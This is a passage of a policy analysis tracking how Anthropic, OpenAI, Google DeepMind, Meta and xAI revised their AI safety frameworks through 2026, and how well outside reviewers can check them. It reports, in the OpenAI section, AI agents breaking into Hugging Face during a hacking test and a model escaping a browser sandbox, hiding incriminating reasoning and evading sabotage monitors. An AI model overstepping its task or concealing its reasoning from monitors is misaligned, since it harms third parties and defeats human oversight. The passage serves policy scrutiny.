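The private scorers, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, can call a company's thresholds too vague or too high, but they must take its test results and security claims largely on trust. The Paris Agreement's expert reviewers, by contrast, can check a country's figures but not judge its target. A company would face both kinds of scrutiny only if a reviewer had the access to check its evidence and the freedom to judge its thresholds.

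Private scorers choose which companies to assess and which criteria to use, while reviewers under the Paris Agreement apply common rules to every country that reports. Thirteen of the twenty signatories are missing from the latest index, including some, such as Naver and Magic, that get little attention elsewhere.

Taking part in the institute's survey is also voluntary, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not complete the 2026 survey. xAI failed to respond for the first time since the index began, and its overall grade fell from a D to an F in the same edition. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies and that more than half had taken part, compared with almost none at first. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but participation has grown and has given outsiders some information they did not have before.

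Private groups can publicly name companies that fall short, which the Paris compliance committee has hesitated to do with countries. METR, for example, lists the companies without a framework. Being listed has not led Mistral or Zhipu to publish one, which is consistent with climate experts' doubts that shaming works on reluctant countries.

Private scorers are quicker than treaty reviewers, but companies can rewrite a framework faster than anyone can grade it. SaferAI's score of 34 per cent for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by November 2026, its fifth version that year. The review of Britain's climate report was published almost ten months after the report was submitted. If a review of Anthropic's policy had begun in January 2026 and taken as long, the version it assessed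 would have been five versions out of date by publication. Some of the changes were large. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally.

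## Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been in force longer than any other AI safety framework, and the company has revised it eight times. Nobody outside the company can stop it from loosening the policy. The policy's history is therefore the best available test of whether a company strengthens its promises when no rule requires it to.

The table lists the main changes, most of them taken from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). "Weaker" means the new version allows something the previous one ruled out, even if Anthropic had a good reason for the change.

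| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Weaker |
| 2.0 | First threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Stronger |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for AI that helps state weapons programmes | Stronger |
| 2.1 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Weaker |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
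| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to hold back a model without adequate safeguards | Weaker |
| 3.0 | Regular risk reports, a public roadmap and some outside review | Stronger |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold | Unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | An independent trust can demand outside review | Stronger |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear |
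| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold | Weaker |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something | Stronger |
| 3.4 | Fewer employees must receive the full risk report | Weaker |

Six of these changes weakened the policy and five strengthened it. Since the start of 2026, every change that strengthened the policy has concerned what Anthropic publishes or who checks it.

### A missed date and a longer interval

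The first version, from September 2023, tied levels of ability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more capable ones. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined and hoped to define them as it learned more. The promise to stop without adequate safeguards was therefore vaguest, from the start, for the most dangerous models.

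The policy also called for a full round of tests every three months. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round three days late, and version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) disclosed the missed date and argued that the extra days had produced better tests and that the short interval encouraged rushed ones. That is plausible, and three days hardly matter, but the company responded to missing its own deadline by doubling the time allowed, and a government that did this with its climate reports would get little sympathy.

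The same review found more important lapses. Some tests had left out standard ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, Anthropic had not designed the tests to leave the margin it had promised for a sixfold increase in scale. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed margin because the available methods could not support a confident figure. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had created much risk. The company deserves credit for publishing them, since outsiders could not have found them.

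Version 2.0 also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was well short of each threshold. This could strengthen or weaken the policy, because it puts the burden of proof on the company but critics can no longer point to a particular test that the model was supposed to pass.

### Insiders, contractors and the first real safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. They include stronger protection for model weights and classifiers, separate AI models that screen questions and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was not sure that its models had crossed the threshold that required these safeguards, but it applied them as a precaution. This is the best evidence that the policy has affected the company's conduct, because Anthropic acted on a conditional promise despite the burden of doing so.

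The company had narrowed the promise that same month. Version 2.2, effective on 14 May, removed sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards) than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway. However, a single thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded copy.

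Anthropic may have been able to meet the older standard too, but outsiders cannot tell. A company that relaxes a standard just as it takes effect invites suspicion that it could not have complied.

The safeguards also had a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic did not run the weapons classifiers on its contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 until April 2026. The added risk was probably modest, because there are fewer contractors than public users and Anthropic knows more about them. But the gap lasted eleven months, and the public learned of it only because Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026.

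### What version 3.0 changed

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

Until then, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. By its own account, this promise applied whatever other developers did. The new policy splits the old duties into two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and one for what the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

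The difference is greatest for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's own plans at this threshold include:

- ambitious research projects on security
- central logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for suspicious conduct by staff or models
- systematic tests of whether its models have acquired harmful goals
- an internal search for jailbreaks that finds more than its paid outside hackers do
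- risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews

The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use the model, or stolen weights, to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The argument should also cover malicious employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic had reduced its own obligation to protect against insiders in 2025, and the new recommendation is more demanding than the earlier obligation but not binding.

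Anthropic gave several reasons. Thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more capable models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards might also be beyond any single company, and Anthropic cited a RAND report describing SL5, the report's highest security level, as "currently not possible".

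The point about ambiguity is correct, but it is a better argument for wider safety margins than for dropping the duty to stop. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in May 2025 and applied the safeguards anyway. The RAND example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the new policy recommends security at roughly SL4, one level below SL5, even for AI that automates research.

The argument about rivals is stronger. Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

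Anthropic was claiming that a pause would leave the world worse off, not just the company, which goes beyond the ordinary free rider's excuse. The claim is stronger for misuse, where one careless rival is enough to cause harm, than for the danger that a company loses control of its own model. Research automation involves both dangers. Any other leading developer could make the same argument, and if all of them accepted it, none would ever pause.

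Much therefore depends on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes its rivals more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because rivals compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reported that those companies then take more interest in it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But companies can also copy each other's weaker commitments, as the weaker promises to pause at all three suggest.

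### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the policy describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. There, a "highly capable" model means one that crosses the AI research threshold.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
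| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

Anthropic reversed the usual form of a competitor clause. Its strictest duties begin only when rivals are either far behind or careful, which has much the same practical effect as the usual form.

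Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models. One rival can show that its model is safe, and the other has barely tested its own. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because Anthropic is not in the lead and not every competitor has strong safeguards. This is what worries people most about a race, and it also seems the most likely situation, since outside experts give the leading developers very different grades.

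The policy also lets Anthropic go ahead when the evidence is uncertain, because its promises to delay require "clear" or "strong" evidence about what competitors have and how well they protect it. Competitors publish little of that information, and Anthropic conceded that it would often lack it and have to use its judgment. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too, but Anthropic was already free to do so and the new wording does not require it to.

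The promise to match a competitor's better safeguards is the more original part. If every company made and kept it, the best practice in each area would gradually spread. SaferAI's comparison suggests that most companies could improve a lot this way. But the most important safeguards may be expensive, and Anthropic promises only to try to match them, and only where it can do so for no more than the competitor spent.

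### Whether version 3.0 fits the Seoul commitments

Undertaking IV of the Seoul text requires a company to hold back a model if it cannot keep the risk below the company's own threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy comes close to this for models that could help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards against this risk at least as strong as they are now, whatever its rivals do. This promise is the clearest ratchet in the policy, though it covers only one kind of danger.

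Anthropic's policy on automated research fits the Seoul commitments poorly. Anthropic names a threshold and describes what adequate safety would look like, but does not promise to stop if its safeguards fall short. If it finds that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk on the world, it may still go ahead, partly because its own models add little to that risk. Its risk report must then compare its safeguards with competitors', set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report.

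This is more honest than going ahead quietly, and it forces the directors to take responsibility. But a company that followed the procedure exactly could release a model it considered dangerous in absolute terms, which undertaking IV is supposed to prevent.

In Anthropic's defence, it published the change and its reasons, as the Seoul text requires, and did so before it had declared any model over the research threshold. But only one of those reasons, that tests are ambiguous, concerns the developing science that the Seoul preamble gives as grounds for such changes. It is also hard to call a limit "pre-defined" if it no longer applies when a rival behaves badly.

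Publishing version 3.0 was probably not a breach in itself. Releasing a model under it while the remaining risk was high would be a breach on the better reading, because Anthropic had promised in Seoul not to do this. The company rated the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models as low, so the question had not yet arisen.

### A roadmap with dates

Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades its own progress in public. It has also promised to try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it. This promise resembles the Paris Agreement's rule on progression, but it applies to the company's work plan rather than its limits on risk.

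By April 2026, Anthropic had met its goals of launching security research projects and finishing an internal study of its data retention. A harder goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the hackers in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It had built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those from bounties it ran between April and September.

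Outsiders can check a dated goal every year, as they can with an NDC but not with a conditional promise. But Anthropic chose the goals, ran the comparison and graded the result. The jailbreak goal also covered only its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, so the result provides little evidence about cyberattacks.

### Four small revisions

Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications, but the next three versions went further. They changed who could check the company and when a threshold would count as crossed.

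Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers, whom Anthropic still proposes. It is the only one of the eight revisions whose changes all clearly strengthened the policy.

Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team make a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Version 3.3 reduced the required damage to a level comparable to that of COVID-19, but it required the model to be more capable. The model must now be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could guide such a project from beginning to end. A model that gave useful help with part of the work might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

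The research threshold changed more often. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic meant doubling the rate of progress itself, which is harder because doubling research effort does not necessarily produce results twice as fast.

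In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, and because the gains multiply, that year's gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Version 3.4 then ruled out one way of reaching the threshold. Suppose easy improvements run out, and researchers without AI could achieve only a threefold gain in a year. With AI they achieve a ninefold gain, which is twice the pace (3 × 3 = 9) but no faster than before the easy improvements ran out. This no longer counts, because Anthropic now compares progress with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may stay steady. That makes sense for the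 purpose, but AI could end up doing most of the company's research without crossing the threshold.

The same revision narrowed who must receive the unredacted risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material. The policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out something important, so a smaller group weakens that check.

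### The first two risk reports

Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover the main threats and the safeguards against them, and explain whether the benefits of the models justify the remaining risk. Governments submit climate reports every two years, and do not have to explain whether the benefits of their emissions justify the risk.

The first report came out with version 3.0. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR reviewed that section and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support the claim (METR, 2026). The policy does not require Anthropic to act on such a finding. Anthropic hopes that reviewers' opinions will influence the public and its own staff, the same kind of pressure that the Paris Agreement relies on.

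The second report appeared on 14 August 2026 and described Anthropic's models as of 15 July. The company raised its estimate of the danger from models with harmful goals from very low to low. It also disclosed the gap in its weapons classifiers and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude, the company's AI, reviews the assessment.

The independent commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports. Some of what Anthropic revealed alarmed him, but the company did not have to reveal it, and he would have expected some mistakes at least as bad. He based his favourable view on the assumption that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

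METR examined two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version and described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

### METR inside the company

METR had much better access for its work on automated research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it was given free use of Anthropic's models.

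Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

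The threshold is a factor of 2, well within this uncertainty. After eleven weeks of privileged access, the reviewer could not establish whether Anthropic was above or below it. This supports the company's complaint that thresholds are ambiguous, and suggests that a weaker reviewer, or one with only a few days, would have had little chance of checking the claim.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

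METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but it would have been more informative to say "about 2".

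Only a reviewer with both versions could find this kind of error. Unlike the Paris Agreement's reviewers, METR could both check the figures and judge the conclusion, and it published its findings less than three months after the report.

Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

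Anthropic's reason for the redactions is legitimate, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would work against the policy's purpose. But the redactions also protect trade secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how much was removed for each reason. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion from it.

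### The threshold reached in November 2026

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026 and had to file a prospectus setting out the risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. By then it was also warning that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold.

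On 10 November, five days after METR's reviews, Anthropic announced in the next version that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain.

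The two statements are compatible because a company can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The system card concerned whether a single model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5.2 was not close to that. The filing concerned the pace of progress. Under the policy, a doubling of that pace counts whether Anthropic has observed it or only expects it. Counting expected doublings is more cautious, because benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research that caused it. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not specify which models it had in mind or when it expected them, and its forecasts were among the evidence it had kept METR from publishing.

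It is also odd that investors heard first. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law may have done more than the policy to prompt the disclosure, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus but not for publishing a vague safety report.

The determination triggered the plans listed at that threshold, several of which Anthropic had already begun and one of which it had finished in October. The determination did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating what else followed.

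Anthropic must get outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. If Anthropic maintains that no existing model has crossed the threshold, its next report might not meet that condition, even though the company has. The promises in the appendix are no more likely to apply, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind or strong evidence that all competitors were careful.

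Anthropic's promise before February 2026 would have barred it from training or deploying the models it was expecting without adequate safeguards. Nobody had fully defined those safeguards, so a determined company might have found a way around the requirement. But it would have had to argue that its safeguards were adequate, and critics could have held it to that claim. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the obligation less than nine months before it would have applied to those models.

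Anthropic slowed down to some extent. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that the company had delayed training. In the essay, Amodei presented Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary first steps towards rules he would like to see in law, including a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. However, he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

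In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserted that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs, but hardly argued for it. In an earlier post on METR's findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that the companies could simply choose to stop.

A voluntary delay can reduce risk as much as a compulsory one while it lasts, but Anthropic can end it at any time, and the policy gives outsiders no standard for judging whether it was long enough. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current, so the company had not yet made the delay compulsory.

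## OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have all revised their safety frameworks since signing the Seoul commitments, though less often than Anthropic. Two of them now also write their frameworks to meet legal requirements.

| Company | Latest framework | Date | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | December 2023 |
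| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | 8 April 2026 | February 2025 |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 | February 2025 (draft), August 2025, December 2025 |

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

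OpenAI (2023) published its first framework five months before the Seoul summit. Under it, OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and could release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) promised a revised version later that year, and published it in April.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High in biology if it can help a novice make a known weapon, and OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, for example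 by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, contrasted this with the old rule against releasing any model above medium risk. The change is smaller than it seems, because the old framework rated models after safeguards were added, so a dangerous model could still pass if its safeguards lowered the score enough. The new version rates the model's abilities first, and OpenAI then judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough. But outsiders could at least quote the old score, whereas deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk is a matter of judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, found the new structure more sensible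 but concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". It noted that the sections on safeguards generally did not state how certain OpenAI had to be that they worked.

The revision also shortened the list of dangers with thresholds. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, partly because studying them fully requires classified information. It also moved a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown to that list, because the theory of how this would cause harm was not yet mature. Self-improvement, previously part of a broader category, got its own thresholds. The revision was stricter on one point that later became important. A model rated High for cyberattacks now needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally.

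### OpenAI's competitor clause

The 2025 version added a competitor clause. If another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

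If a rival released a model that guided novices through making a known pathogen and refused no requests, OpenAI could be more protective than that rival with very little effort. Only the test of overall risk would really constrain it. That test becomes easier to pass as the rival behaves worse, because a terrorist who can already use the rival's model gains less from OpenAI's. Undertaking IV of the Seoul commitments makes no exception for careless rivals, so OpenAI would probably break it by using the clause to release a model whose risk exceeded OpenAI's own threshold.

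Another passage could have the same effect with less publicity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to announce that a rival's conduct affected the result.

### The first model at Critical

OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its framework in the summer of 2026. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test, and California later sued the company over the incident. OpenAI then found that Astra, a different unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

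| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was at Critical |
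| 3 September | Released Astra |

The evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold was strong. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported. In another assessment, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

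It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stricter controls such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and constant monitoring. The company stopped the work that did not meet these controls and continued the rest. If the list counts as the specified Critical standard, OpenAI was free to continue from the day it published the list; otherwise, it should have stopped all development of Astra.

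The framework supports OpenAI's reading, because it requires the company only to specify the safeguards and lets it decide what is adequate. But the framework also records that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical, and OpenAI did not do so. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still promised a revision. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard for Critical safeguards when it already had a model that needed them. OpenAI kept the threshold and announced that Astra had crossed it, which is different from raising a threshold after failing a test. But the company still decides how much protection is enough while it is waiting to release a product.

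During the delay, OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work. It estimated that the new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the activity it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company described the measures as part of a broader tightening, not simply a reaction to the break-in. OpenAI had concentrated its earlier monitoring on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, and the Hugging Face incident exposed that it had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The framework's rule on misbehaving models did not clearly apply either, since a test is arguably not a "large-scale internal deployment".

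OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems are supposed to catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI also repeated the hardest tasks from the hacking test involved in the July break-in, but added nearby security systems as tempting targets. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack these systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

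But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Much of the monitoring relies on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Astra was better at controlling that text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. OpenAI noted that these results came mainly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide. They still weaken one of the safeguards the release depended on, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them the day it released the model.

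OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough for the release to comply with undertaking IV, and nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule that judgment.

Version 2 apparently remained in use after Astra's release, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still uses its categories and levels. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the latest Astra model is now at High for self-improvement as well. This level requires stronger security but does not stop development.

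### Google's longer list of risks

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. The framework centres on thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind (2024) set for autonomous models, biological threats, cyberattacks and automated AI research. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) added deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's goals.

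Version 2.0 also contained a competitor clause. Google presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own use of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This was looser than OpenAI's clause because it did not require Google to confirm that a rival had released a dangerous model, announce that it was relaxing its safeguards, or stay more careful than the rival. It was also a forerunner of Anthropic's 2026 policy, which likewise separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

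In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google's framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* says the threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework five months earlier, though the two companies had access to much the same research. Version 3.0 also expanded oversight of models that Google uses internally.

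Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision tightened security. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes a new standard for misuse risks that builds on RAND's second security level. The standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic had loosened its requirements on insiders a year earlier. The review praises a new class of capability level, called a TCL, but criticises a "thin" section on governance and continued reliance on Google's internal judgment. Google DeepMind promises to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate", which leaves it almost as much discretion as the Seoul text does.

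Google has therefore widened its framework with each revision and made at least part of it stricter. That is close to a ratchet on the subjects it covers, but not on pausing, where the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had retreated.

### Meta's test of unique danger

Meta published its first framework, version 1.1, on 3 February 2025, a week before the Seoul deadline. Meta (2025) started from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and worked back to the abilities that would make them possible. Meta would stop developing a model at the highest risk level, meaning one that would "uniquely enable" such an outcome and whose risk Meta could not reduce. It would not release a model at the next level down, meaning one that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe without making it possible.

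The word "uniquely" works somewhat like a competitor clause. If a rival has already released a model that makes the same attack possible, Meta could argue that the rule on stopping does not apply because its own model is no longer the only way to carry out the attack. Meta would not have to confirm the rival's conduct in public or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, notes that Meta also considers a model's benefits under the framework.

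Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this document in April 2026. It still covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and it adds loss of control. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version "more rigorous" and announced a safety report on its Muse Spark model. However, the same reviewers also counted Meta among the companies that had retreated on pausing.

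### xAI's draft and its successors

xAI published a draft on 10 February 2025, the day the AI Action Summit opened. xAI (2025) expected the draft to apply only to future models "not currently in development", and planned an updated version within three months. That would have been 10 May. The final version appeared on 20 August, 102 days late.

The Seoul wording comes closest to settling xAI's case because it set a deadline. On that date, xAI had only a draft that did not apply to any model it had released or was building. That was more than eight other signatories had produced by the end of the year, but xAI did not meet the deadline in substance, and it then missed the later one it had set for itself.

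In the August version, xAI (2025) described thresholds that it "may utilize". Two of them were specific enough to check easily, which is rare among the frameworks. To meet them, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests in xAI's tests and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second threshold is very lenient, since a model that lied in 49 per cent of the test cases would pass.

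The next two versions moved closer to the language of regulators. In December 2025, xAI (2025) renamed the document and stated that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI. In June 2026, xAI (2026) borrowed terms from the European Union's code of practice and sorted the behaviour it tests into three groups:

- potential for abuse, such as being easy to jailbreak
- worrying tendencies, such as deceiving users
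- abilities with both good and harmful uses, such as hacking

The Future of Life Institute was assessing the previous version when it criticised xAI for having no procedure linking its thresholds to release decisions. The latest version names more kinds of dangerous behaviour, but this does not by itself provide such a procedure.

### Who may change the frameworks

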